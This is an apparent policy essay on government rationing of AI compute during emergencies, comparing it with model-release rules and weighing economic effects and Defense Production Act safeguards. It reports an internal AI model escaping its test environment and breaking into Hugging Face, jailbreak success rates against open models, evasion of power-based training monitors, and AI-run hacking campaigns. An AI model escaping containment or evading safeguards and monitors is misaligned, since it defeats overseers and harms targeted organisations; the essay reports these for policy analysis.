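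A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise, which greatly varied the work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. A full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of the disguised runs.

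In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. This would be a strong deterrent under rationing, because compute would be scarce. However, the evidence comes from simulated power readings, and other machines with a regular cycle could set off the alarm.

These methods would help the government check that a building had obeyed an order to switch from training to inference. They can't show whether the inference is protecting a hospital or writing advertisements, because a power meter doesn't measure content. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that enforcement needs a workable distinction between inference, safety research and capability research, and a power meter can't make even that distinction. Plan A, a proposal defended by Astral Codex Ten, would eventually require data centres that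 train AI models to prove that they are running the code they claim to run, but the technology isn't ready.

For now, somebody has to read a sample of the job records. Agencies could have their own inspectors general, who can see secret work, do this and report only the totals to the allocation office. Sastry and colleagues discuss privacy-preserving monitoring, which would reveal less and would matter most if the office also wanted to check civilian customers. In an emergency lasting a few weeks, the most likely abuse is an agency using priority hours for routine work, which an auditor could find much sooner by checking a list of jobs than an engineer could by measuring electrical current.

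### Releasing what nobody uses

Agencies will sometimes claim more hours than they use. If they used only 192,000 of their 240,000 hours, the provider could return the other 48,000 to civilian customers. Those customers' loss would then fall from 120,000 hours to 72,000, or about 3% of their use.

When a reserved chip had been idle for, say, ten minutes, the provider would automatically lend it to a customer who accepted interruption, and take it back when the agency needed it again. An agency that left its hours unused for several days would lose part of its share. Agencies could then run pointless jobs to protect their shares, so the office should also charge them for the hours they hold.

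Released computing hours help only if somebody can use them. Ten minutes on a few hundred chips is enough for a batch of small inference jobs but not for a training run that needs thousands of chips for a week. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* similarly argues that rules that free inference compute help only to the extent that customers can use it.

The system also needs an end date, because otherwise each agency would have a reason to argue that the emergency wasn't over. The consortium's executive committee advised the council to define in advance when a reserve would stand down, and the final plan made the return to normal one of the programme office's duties.

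### Should the government fix a price or a quantity?

An order to set aside 240,000 hours fixes a quantity and leaves the cost uncertain. The government could instead offer a fixed price and accept as many hours as providers wanted to sell. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two approaches in 1974, for a planner who doesn't know exactly what suppliers' costs will be. In a simple version of his result:

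advantage of fixing the price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here *b* is how quickly the value of another hour falls as the government gets more hours, *c* is how quickly the cost of another hour rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost. A fixed price is better if the value falls more slowly than the cost rises, and a fixed quantity is better if the value falls faster, because getting the wrong number of hours would then lose a lot of value.

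Suppose officials expect 240,000 hours to be the right amount at $11 an hour, but the cost may turn out $2 an hour higher or lower. Suppose also that the cost of an hour rises by 50 cents with every further 10,000 hours. At a fixed price of $11, providers would sell the government 200,000 hours if costs were high and 280,000 if they were low.

For routine monitoring of networks, that variation hardly matters. If each additional 10,000 hours lowered the value of an hour by only 10 cents, a fixed price would be better by an average of $32,000 a day. In an emergency, however, a shortfall of 40,000 hours might leave hospitals unchecked. If each additional 10,000 hours lowered the value of an hour by $2, a fixed quantity would be better by $120,000 a day.

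A large cyberattack strengthens the case for fixing the quantity of compute the government gets rather than the price it pays. Companies' own demand would push up the cost of compute, so at a fixed price, providers would offer the government fewer hours when it needed more.

However, the formula somewhat overstates the case for rationing. It assumes that a fixed quantity of compute comes from the users who would lose the least by giving it up, but an order that cuts every customer's compute by 5% doesn't achieve that. The government can also buy a fixed quantity at whatever the market price is, if it has the time and money. So the formula supports securing a fixed amount of compute in an emergency, but not necessarily by compulsion.

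### Ranking, buying, standby contracts and trading

*Administrative ranking* works best when an emergency is sudden and short and officials know roughly which jobs matter most. It needs no negotiation, and a poor agency can get computing hours as easily as a rich one. It works less well the longer it lasts, because claims grow and officials lose track of what work they are displacing.

*Buying at the market price* suits steady, predictable needs. At $11 an hour, the full 240,000 hours would cost $2.64 million a day, or about $964 million a year. The seller gives up its least valuable work first, so no official has to find out what that is. According to MeriTalk, the US government's AI Action Plan supports spot and forward markets in compute. In a forward market, an agency could agree in March on the price of hours in September, which would protect it if prices rose. A rise is a serious possibility.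 *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

*Standby contracts* are the best choice when the government can foresee the kind of emergency but not its date. They resemble the airlines' pledges to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Suppose the provider rents the 240,000 hours at a 20% discount to customers who accept interruption, and the government covers the discount. If the government needed the hours on 30 days of the year and paid full price on those days, it would spend about $256 million, compared with $964 million for buying them all year. The main danger is that the provider signs up more standby customers than it can serve at once. The office would have to count each pledged chip only once and test the arrangement before relying on it.

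*Tradable entitlements* work better in a long shortage with many users, when officials can't tell whose work is most valuable. Each user would receive a ration of accelerator-hours and could sell part of it. A hospital that had lost 5% of its compute could buy some back from a video company. Agencies could also swap hours on different dates, which is the closest they can come to saving them. For example, public health, which gets 24,000 hours a day under proportional cuts, might lend cyber defence 20,000 hours today in return for 20,000 next week.

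*Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that the first distribution of hours affects how efficiently people use them, as well as who gets rich, because bargaining costs are substantial. If bargaining cost nothing, by the economist Ronald Coase's argument, the hours would end up with the users who valued them most, whoever held them at the start. A large cloud company might also disrupt trading by buying up entitlements to keep them from its competitors.

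Someone would have to distribute the first allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes a trading scheme to reward efficient AI, discusses basing allowances on benchmarks for different products. Officials could perhaps agree on such benchmarks during a shortage lasting a year or two, but they would be very unlikely to do so in the first week of a cyberattack.

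## Which risks of model release would rationing reduce, and which would it miss?

Rationing limits how much work AI models can do, while a release rule limits who can use a particular model. Rationing would hardly hinder a criminal who needs one successful break-in, but it could seriously hinder one who wants thousands. A release rule can stop both criminals if neither can get a similar model elsewhere.

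The table compares the two policies for seven risks, assuming that the government can enforce whichever it chooses.

| Risk | Rationing compute | Release rule |
|---|---|---|
| A single cyberattack | Little effect, because one attempt is cheap | Can keep the attacker from the model or require safeguards |
| A mass campaign | Cuts the number of attacks if each victim takes fresh computing work | Works until attackers get a similar model |
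| Help with biological weapons | Almost no effect | Tests and refusals can come before any harm |
| Model theft | Limits how widely a thief can use the copy | Little effect, since thieves don't ask permission |
| Open-weight release | Still reaches large users in known data centres | Has one chance, before publication |
| Unsafe use inside the developer | Can limit its scale | Misses it, unless the rule covers internal use |
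| Accidents by autonomous agents | Fewer agents, but each is as accident-prone as before | Tests may find the fault, if they come early enough |

### One attack or ten thousand

Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of a simulated company network had a median cost of $168 with the model's safeguards off. At that price, a criminal with $1.68 million could pay for 10,000 runs, enough to attack 10,000 companies once each. If rationing cut that budget by 90%, 9,000 of those companies would escape attack. But a criminal targeting a single company, who could have paid for ten attempts, could still make one attempt.

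A run against a real company with a security team will often fail. If *n* runs each succeed with probability *p*:

expected break-ins = n × p

chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that a run succeeds | Expected break-ins, 10,000 runs | Expected break-ins, 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one, 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
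| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 63% | 10% |

The cut always reduces the expected number of break-ins tenfold. Its effect on the chance of at least one depends on how hard the targets are. So rationing does give some protection against a single disaster if success would take thousands of attempts, as it should against the control system of a power grid. (The formula treats the runs as independent. If the first thousand all failed for the same reason, the next nine thousand probably would too, and the ration would prevent less.)

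Criminals also choose their victims, so if rationing forced them to cut their targets from 10,000 companies to 1,000, they would drop the poorest and best defended first. If the 1,000 they kept were the richest and held half of the money, the 90% cut in attacks would protect only the other half.

Rationing would also miss mass attacks that need almost no compute per victim. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who loaded a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

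Firefox has 200 million users, and an attacker can reuse the finished attack code on any of them whose browser still has the flaw, without running the model again. At $11 per accelerator-hour, $1,000 buys about 91 accelerator-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 accelerators supplies in under six minutes.

Rationing would do more to limit attacks that need new work for each victim. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks, stay there and spread, all of which takes inference. Spies have already started using AI this way. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions an espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, and suspected Chinese attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. But a state that runs such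 a campaign probably has its own data centres, so another country's rationing would mainly affect criminals who rent computing power.

Officials would still have to find those criminals. The 10,000-run campaign takes about 153,000 accelerator-hours, or 212 accelerators for a month. That is about 0.2% of capacity at a cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators, so the campaign would look much like any other small customer. An across-the-board cut of 5% would reduce the campaign by 5% at most, and a criminal who expects a large ransom can outbid a hospital for the remaining capacity. To reduce the campaign by close to 90%, the government would need a low limit on computing power for unverified customers and identity checks good enough to stop one person from opening ten accounts.

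### Help with biological weapons

Generating a hundred answers about biological weapons, at 10 million tokens each, would take about 278 accelerator-hours and cost roughly $3,000. Any ration large enough for ordinary research would also allow this.

Release rules suit this risk much better, because officials can test a model's knowledge before the public gets access and require that the model refuse dangerous requests. The tests must allow plenty of compute, though, because a model that seems harmless with little compute may be dangerous with more. Ord points out that if longer reasoning can make up for weaker training, more models can reach the level that a weapon-maker needs.

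Neither rationing compute nor regulating releases deals well with small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance is limited because some of these models are dangerous despite using little compute. A release rule that identifies risky models by their training compute would miss them too.

Some general models also don't refuse risky requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the risky ones. Once such a model is public, the best remaining protection is probably outside AI, such as controls on who can buy dangerous biological materials.

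### Stolen and copied models

A release rule binds the developer, so it doesn't restrict somebody who steals the model's file. Rationing computing power would restrict the thief to some extent, because the thief must still run the model somewhere. It would most hinder a thief who wants to sell a rival service to millions of people, and would barely affect a spy agency that wants to break into ten ministries, because that takes much less computing power.

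A model that is held back from release can still be stolen from the developer's servers. Leicht expects officials to ask companies how they can be sure nobody will steal a model from their data centres. A government could address this risk with security standards, whether or not it also restricted releases or rationed compute.

A copier can also reproduce a model without stealing the file, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Leicht expects officials to see this technique, called distillation, as a reason to object to open access. Since distillation depends on volume, a limit on tokens per customer could hinder it and would be a milder remedy than restricting access. It would have the usual weakness that a copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

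### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index of ability. That model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the score 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

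Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The July estimate was for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged that model "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

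The gap seems to have held since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A rule that keeps a dangerous hacking model from the public gives defenders about half a year. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April, selected organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic researchers wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against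 the safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI found much the same with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome the refusal.

After publication, the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The filters that helped bring Fable 5 back to the market wouldn't work either, Leicht explains, because users can remove the guardrails from a model they have downloaded. Any conditions have to come beforehand, and the two leading Chinese companies have tried some:

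- Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software. Moonshot's approach is more promising, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, perhaps because attacking a network takes skills besides writing exploits. An American rule couldn't have required a company in Beijing to take either step, and the White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

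### What it takes to run one

A ration can reach a model that has been public for years, provided that it runs on chips officials can find. The minimum hardware depends mainly on memory:

memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes. It would need 19 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes each. A standard server holds eight B300s, which would leave some memory for the text the model is processing. At $11 per chip-hour, the server would cost $88 an hour.

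The open model that scores highest on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability is much smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at half a byte each. It would fit on a single B300 chip, or on three H100s with memory left over for running it.

A criminal group could own such a machine without appearing in a cloud company's records. Even a gaming computer may eventually be enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. Rationing data centres therefore does little to limit small-scale use of abilities that the best models had a year earlier.

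Large-scale use of open models still needs data centres. One company that hosts them processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. At 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator, that would take about 463,000 accelerators. The true number may be far lower, since many of the tokens are probably input, which accelerators process faster than output, but even a tenth as many would be too many to hide outside a data centre. Rationing can therefore limit this kind of use after a model has been released, when a release rule no longer can.

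### Cheaper tasks and foreign data centres

A fixed ration restrains attackers less as models get more efficient. The cost of a takeover fell 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released about two and a half months apart. If costs kept falling at that rate, they would be down 90% after about six months, and an attacker who had lost 90% of the original compute could again do 10,000 runs. This extrapolates from two models by one company, so the real pace could be quite different.

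Switching to a cheaper model has a similar effect. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed dollar budget could therefore do about 45 times as much of that work by switching. The saving in accelerator-hours is probably smaller, because a closed model's price may include more profit. This is a good reason to ration hours instead of spending. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated corporate network, so it can't replace the more expensive model in every attack.

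Officials could lower the ceiling as attacks came to require less computing power, but a lower ceiling would affect more harmless users. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. If officials followed that advice, rationing would no longer limit an attack once it required only small-scale computing.

Work can also move abroad. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

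remaining runs = original runs × (1 − cut × (1 − share of displaced work that moves))

If rationing cut 10,000 runs by 90% and half of the displaced runs moved abroad, 1,000 would remain at home and 4,500 would continue elsewhere, so the total would fall by only 45%. Criminals can move their work more easily than hospitals and banks, which often can't send their data to a foreign provider, so the share that moves is probably highest among the people the government most wants to stop.

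Release rules, like rationing, don't bind developers in other countries. Leicht expects American officials to respond to Chinese open models by quietly pressuring the big cloud companies that host them. If so, a policy about releases would in practice become a policy about who can use data centres, and it would still apply only within the United States.

### Inside the developer's own company

An ordinary release rule doesn't apply while a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Leicht, nobody had instructed it to do this, and Booz Allen reports that it discovered previously unknown flaws on its own. A release rule would have applied too late unless it also required tests before internal use, as the SAFE AI draft in Congress would.

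Rationing probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in either, because a company testing its best model would still have had enough compute for the test. Stronger barriers around the test environment would have been a much more direct remedy.

Rationing can reduce the number of tasks AI agents run, and so the number of chances for an accident. If agents cause one serious accident per million tasks and a developer runs 5 million tasks a day, it should expect five accidents a day. Halving its compute would cut that to 2.5, but would also halve the useful work. Halving the accident rate through better design would prevent just as many accidents without reducing the useful work. Rationing is therefore an inefficient way to make agents safer, and makes most sense when nobody yet knows how to lower the accident rate.

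If a developer uses thousands of agents to build its next model, a limit on internal compute would slow this work and give people more time to notice trouble. A rule that covers only public releases can't do that.

The limit could also reduce safety monitoring. A developer can have a second model watch its agents for dangerous behaviour, but running that model also takes computing power. A company that suddenly lost a tenth of its chips might cut monitoring before research. To prevent this, the order would have to exempt monitoring or require a minimum amount of it.

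### Giving defenders a head start

Testing a model before release can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched it, and the results supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for the model's hacking ability. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected its simulated network "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. Officials who only rationed chips might have learned of this ability only after it had caused harm.

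If the government then limits the release to selected defenders, computing power partly determines how much they can do before attackers catch up. The illustrative programme of 10 million network tests for 100,000 defence suppliers would need about 35,000 accelerators to finish in six months, or about 71,000 if attackers were only three months behind. A shorter lag makes the release rule less valuable and makes it more valuable to give defenders priority for computing power, provided that somebody can fix the weaknesses the tests find.

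Early access for defenders and reserved computing capacity can therefore support each other. Defenders who get a model early may still have to wait for chips if no capacity is reserved for them, as White House officials reportedly feared in April. Reserving capacity doesn't stop attackers from using the model on the first day if it is released to everyone at once.

Open models complicate this plan because they help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit people securing their systems. A ban on open releases would take those tools away from organisations that no government had selected for early access.

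A commentary in Lawfare rejects the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desk at home, and concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. That is probably the right long-term aim, but in late 2026 the open model that matches Mythos 5 still needs a large server. Tightening security also takes time and inference, and a temporary release limit combined with priority for defenders' work could give them more of both.

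The combination would be excessive for everyday crime. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. A wave of attacks on hospitals would justify that, but most ordinary fraud wouldn't, because courts can punish it afterwards.

Even for hospitals, the release limit should be temporary. Once an open-weight model is as capable as the closed one, keeping the closed model from ordinary customers protects little and may leave them with worse tools than their attackers have. The government could then lift the release limit but keep capping the computing power of large, unverified users as long as the cap made mass attacks harder.

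## Who would gain and lose if governments decided who gets computing power?

When a government claims computing power, the agency that wanted it gains and the displaced customers lose. The companies that own the chips may also gain, because their remaining capacity becomes more valuable.

### Prices for everyone else

For the cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators, a 10% set-aside leaves civilian customers with about 5% fewer hours than they had been using. Nobody can install more chips within days, so the price rises until customers want 5% less:

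percentage rise in price ≈ percentage of supply lost ÷ price elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. Suppose it is 0.5, which is only a guess. If every other provider had received the same order and customers could not buy computing power elsewhere, the price would rise by about 10%, from $11 to $12.10 an hour.

| Per day | Before the order | During the order |
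|---|---|---|
| Civilian accelerator-hours | 2.28 million | 2.16 million |
| Civilian price per hour | $11.00 | $12.10 |
| Civilian payments | $25.1 million | $26.1 million |
| Government payments, at $11 an hour | $0 | $2.6 million |

The provider takes in $3.7 million more a day than before. If customers were twice as sensitive to price, it would still gain about $2.5 million, nearly all of it from the government.

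The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026). Customers with long leases keep their old price, so the increase falls on those who rent by the hour.

Most of the government's known needs are too small to have much effect on the general price of computing power. Claiming 20,000 accelerators would remove roughly 0.1% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, which on the same assumptions would add a few cents to an hourly price of $11. A claim on one model is different, because a few thousand accelerators could be a large part of its developer's capacity for that model.

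### Agencies, companies and users

The gains would be uneven, because the Pentagon can send its own staff to make its case to an allocation office, while a small-town hospital or water company would have to rely on an agency to request computing hours on its behalf.

Developers with spare capacity would gain, including the start-ups that, according to The Information, had rented too many servers by December 2026. A developer with 20,000 spare accelerators would earn an extra $528,000 a day by subletting them at $12.10 an hour instead of $11. A developer whose chips are all busy would have to turn customers away, and some would move to a competitor that the order didn't affect. If agencies all want the best model, its developer would carry most of the burden.

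Besides higher prices, large cloud companies would benefit from already having lawyers, government contracts and staff with security clearances. These make a rated order easier to handle, and most start-ups have none of them. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects only the "few big startups that could afford to hire the lawyers and lobbyists" to get full access to the best models. He is describing limits on access to models, but a priority list for chips would create much the same advantage.

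Academic researchers often have fixed grants, so if the price of computing time rose 10%, they could buy 9% fewer hours. But they could gain if the government used its powers on their behalf. Joel Dodge of Vanderbilt University has proposed that the executive branch use the Defense Production Act to acquire chips for a public cloud.

Ordinary users typically pay a fixed monthly subscription or nothing, so they would probably notice lower usage limits, slower answers or a smaller model before a higher price. They would also benefit if the computing time diverted from them protected their hospital or bank, though they could not easily tell whether it had.

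### Would companies build fewer data centres?

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States. In the model, the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late would reduce that by about $550 million. Raising revenue by 5% would have a larger effect, adding about 8.5% to the data centre's value.

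If losses work the same way, a permanent set-aside that cost the owner 10% of its revenue would reduce the data centre's value by 17%, or $1.7 billion. That is about three times the cost of opening a year late and would give investors a good reason to build elsewhere. An order that took the same 10% without payment for only 30 days a year would reduce the data centre's revenue by 0.8% and its value by about $140 million. If the government paid the normal price, the owner would lose very little.

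Investors care about the timing of losses as well as their average size. They count on the occasional months when compute is scarce and expensive, and a government is most likely to claim capacity in those months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that using the Defense Production Act to prioritize some customers for scarce electrical equipment could misfire, and advise governments to "unlock, rather than direct, supply".

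Guaranteed government demand can instead encourage construction. The modelled data centre sells 70% of its hours. If an agency contracted for another 3.5% of the capacity, revenue would rise by 5% and the data centre's value by about $850 million. The encouragement would be strongest when private demand looks doubtful, as it began to when rents fell in November. An owner who already expects to sell every hour gains little from another customer at the same price.

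Title III of the Act, which pays companies to expand production, is designed for this. Tucker (2024) notes that President Roosevelt used its predecessors to increase American aluminium production sevenfold in the 1940s. Chip production would take longer to increase, because the government would have to support new factories as well as data centres.

The R Street Institute's *You can't grow the economy by abusing government authority* objects that the Act "merely reshuffles resources" and gives companies no incentive to keep investing. R Street was criticising support for solar panels and heat pumps. The objection fits priority orders better, because a priority order only moves capacity from one customer to another, whereas a long purchase contract can pay for a building that wouldn't otherwise exist.

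### Favouritism and punishment

Whoever controls the priority list can hand out something valuable. At the prices in the example, a company that could rent 10,000 accelerators at $11 an hour while its competitors paid $12.10 would save about $7.9 million a month. It could reasonably spend millions on lobbying to get on the list.

The history of the Defense Production Act gives little confidence that "national defence" would keep the list short. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. According to the Conference Board, a business research group, the government used it to hire translators during Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* mocks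 the Biden White House for declaring home insulation "essential to the national defense". In October 2026 the Trump administration used the Act to try to lower fuel prices, though experts doubted it would work, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

Priorities also change with the party in power. The Trump administration removed solar panels and heat pumps from the Act's scope and added copper, potash and gold to the minerals it covers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The data centre in the Carnegie model operates for twelve years, or three presidential terms. A company that relied on priority status for its computing power could lose that status after any election.

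American Affairs argues that critics who want to confine the Act to defence misunderstand its origins and purposes. A shortage of baby formula or an attack on hospital computers can be an emergency. A broad list of purposes is easier to defend than officials' freedom to choose who benefits, which has a worse recent record.

Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 for purchases under the Act, and the law gave no further direction. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the energy secretary joined a Republican congressman in a toss-up race to announce $42 million for a gas pipeline, Roll Call reported. He joined another Republican with a serious challenger to announce up to $50 million for power lines. Vice President JD Vance announced support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the state's Republican Senate candidate.

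The timing doesn't prove that officials chose the projects to win votes, and these are subsidies, not rationing orders. But officials might be even more tempted to hand out compute, because a set-aside needs no appropriation from Congress and customers whose service slows as a result may never learn why.

The government may also have a financial interest in who gets computing power. It now holds stakes in 35 companies, according to *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* (Lincicome, 2026). An official deciding whether one of those companies or its competitor gets scarce chips would have a conflict of interest even without pressure from the White House.

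Punishment is a more serious danger than favouritism, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 shows. According to the American Security Project, the Pentagon threatened the company with the Act and with a supply-chain label that the government had previously used only for companies from adversary countries, such as Russia's Kaspersky Lab. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Congress hadn't passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute pointed out that blacklisting one company also shows others what the government is willing to do.

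Control over compute would let officials punish critics less visibly. AI developers rent much of their capacity, so an official could delay a critic's next model by sending rated orders to the critic's cloud provider. The orders wouldn't have to mention the critic, and each might have a plausible defence purpose.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against "extraordinary" government intervention in AI, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it does three things:

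- It acts on expected harm before there is evidence of actual harm.
- It restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It relies on unilateral power, such as an emergency declaration, and bypasses the normal process of making policy.

Critics mainly object to restrictions on which models companies may release. They argue that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because other developers soon match the best models. To gain more time, they say, a government would have to keep adding controls on open-weight models and perhaps on research. They ask supporters of the restrictions to say in advance at what point they would stop adding controls.

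By these tests, rationing during a cyberattack looks better than a release rule on the first point, because the harm has already begun. It looks worse on the second, because a release rule restricts the company whose product might be dangerous, while rationing may take chips from an architect or a video studio with no connection to the attack. The two are about equal on the third, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention the Defense Production Act as an example of the unilateral action that tempts governments.

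They would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. That work also takes inference, so the government would still need compute. Most of it is planned, however, so the state could pay for it out of an ordinary budget.

Proponents of the resilience plan admit its weak point, which is that it needs Congress, several agencies and thousands of local institutions to act together. The federal government isn't well known for managing that. If it fails, officials will face the emergency with few tools except the extraordinary ones.

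### Companies already ration access

Without government rationing, developers still choose which customers get priority. Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos, and OpenAI did much the same with its Daybreak programme. Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments checking Anthropic's list of partners and finding only a limited selection of American corporations. Developers also decide whose usage limits to tighten when chips run short, and no law requires them to publish their criteria or hear appeals.

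This is a good reply to anyone who compares political rationing with an open market. A public office would at least have to answer to courts, auditors and voters, and would have less reason to favour whoever pays most.

But a company's refusal is usually less final, because a customer whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. A government order can bind all the American suppliers. A cloud company also can't prosecute a customer who complains. Since the summer of 2026, when the White House reportedly began approving the developers' partner lists, some applicants have had to satisfy both a company and the government, and neither has published its criteria.

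### Which safeguards have worked?

Expiry dates have the best record of limiting such powers. Douglas Bell writes in a history for the Army War College that the Defense Production Act originally had to be renewed every year, and that Congress changed and limited its powers even during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire in 1953. This ended the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit, without the need for a repeal vote.

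Expiry dates work less well once renewal becomes routine, as it has for the rest of the Act. An order to set aside compute should therefore have its own short time limit, perhaps 30 days, after which officials would have to justify it again with new figures.

*Appeals to the courts* have worked too, but slowly. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. A start-up that loses its chips this week can't wait years. It would need the right to request a hearing, held within days by someone outside the allocation office, even though the order is addressed to its cloud provider.

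*Compensation* protects civilian customers who lose computing time and discourages agencies from exaggerating their claims. Refunding the 120,000 hours these customers lose each day, at $11 each, would add $1.32 million to the agency's daily bill of $2.64 million. Some evidence from the electricity grid suggests that charging for a place in a queue reduces false demand. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. The effect on agencies would probably be weaker because they spend public money, but each would still have to give up something else in its budget.

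*Published rules* are the safeguard most obviously missing from current practice. The law professor Deborah Pearlstein, quoted by Cardozo School of Law, thought using the Act in an emergency "should be a no brainer". She also noted that it gives power to the president alone, "unconstrained by expert guidance or necessary processes". Rules written before a shortage would make favouritism easier to spot, because an official who put a donor's company ahead of a hospital would have to break them. The office could keep the agencies' work secret by publishing only the criteria and the total hours for each class of use.

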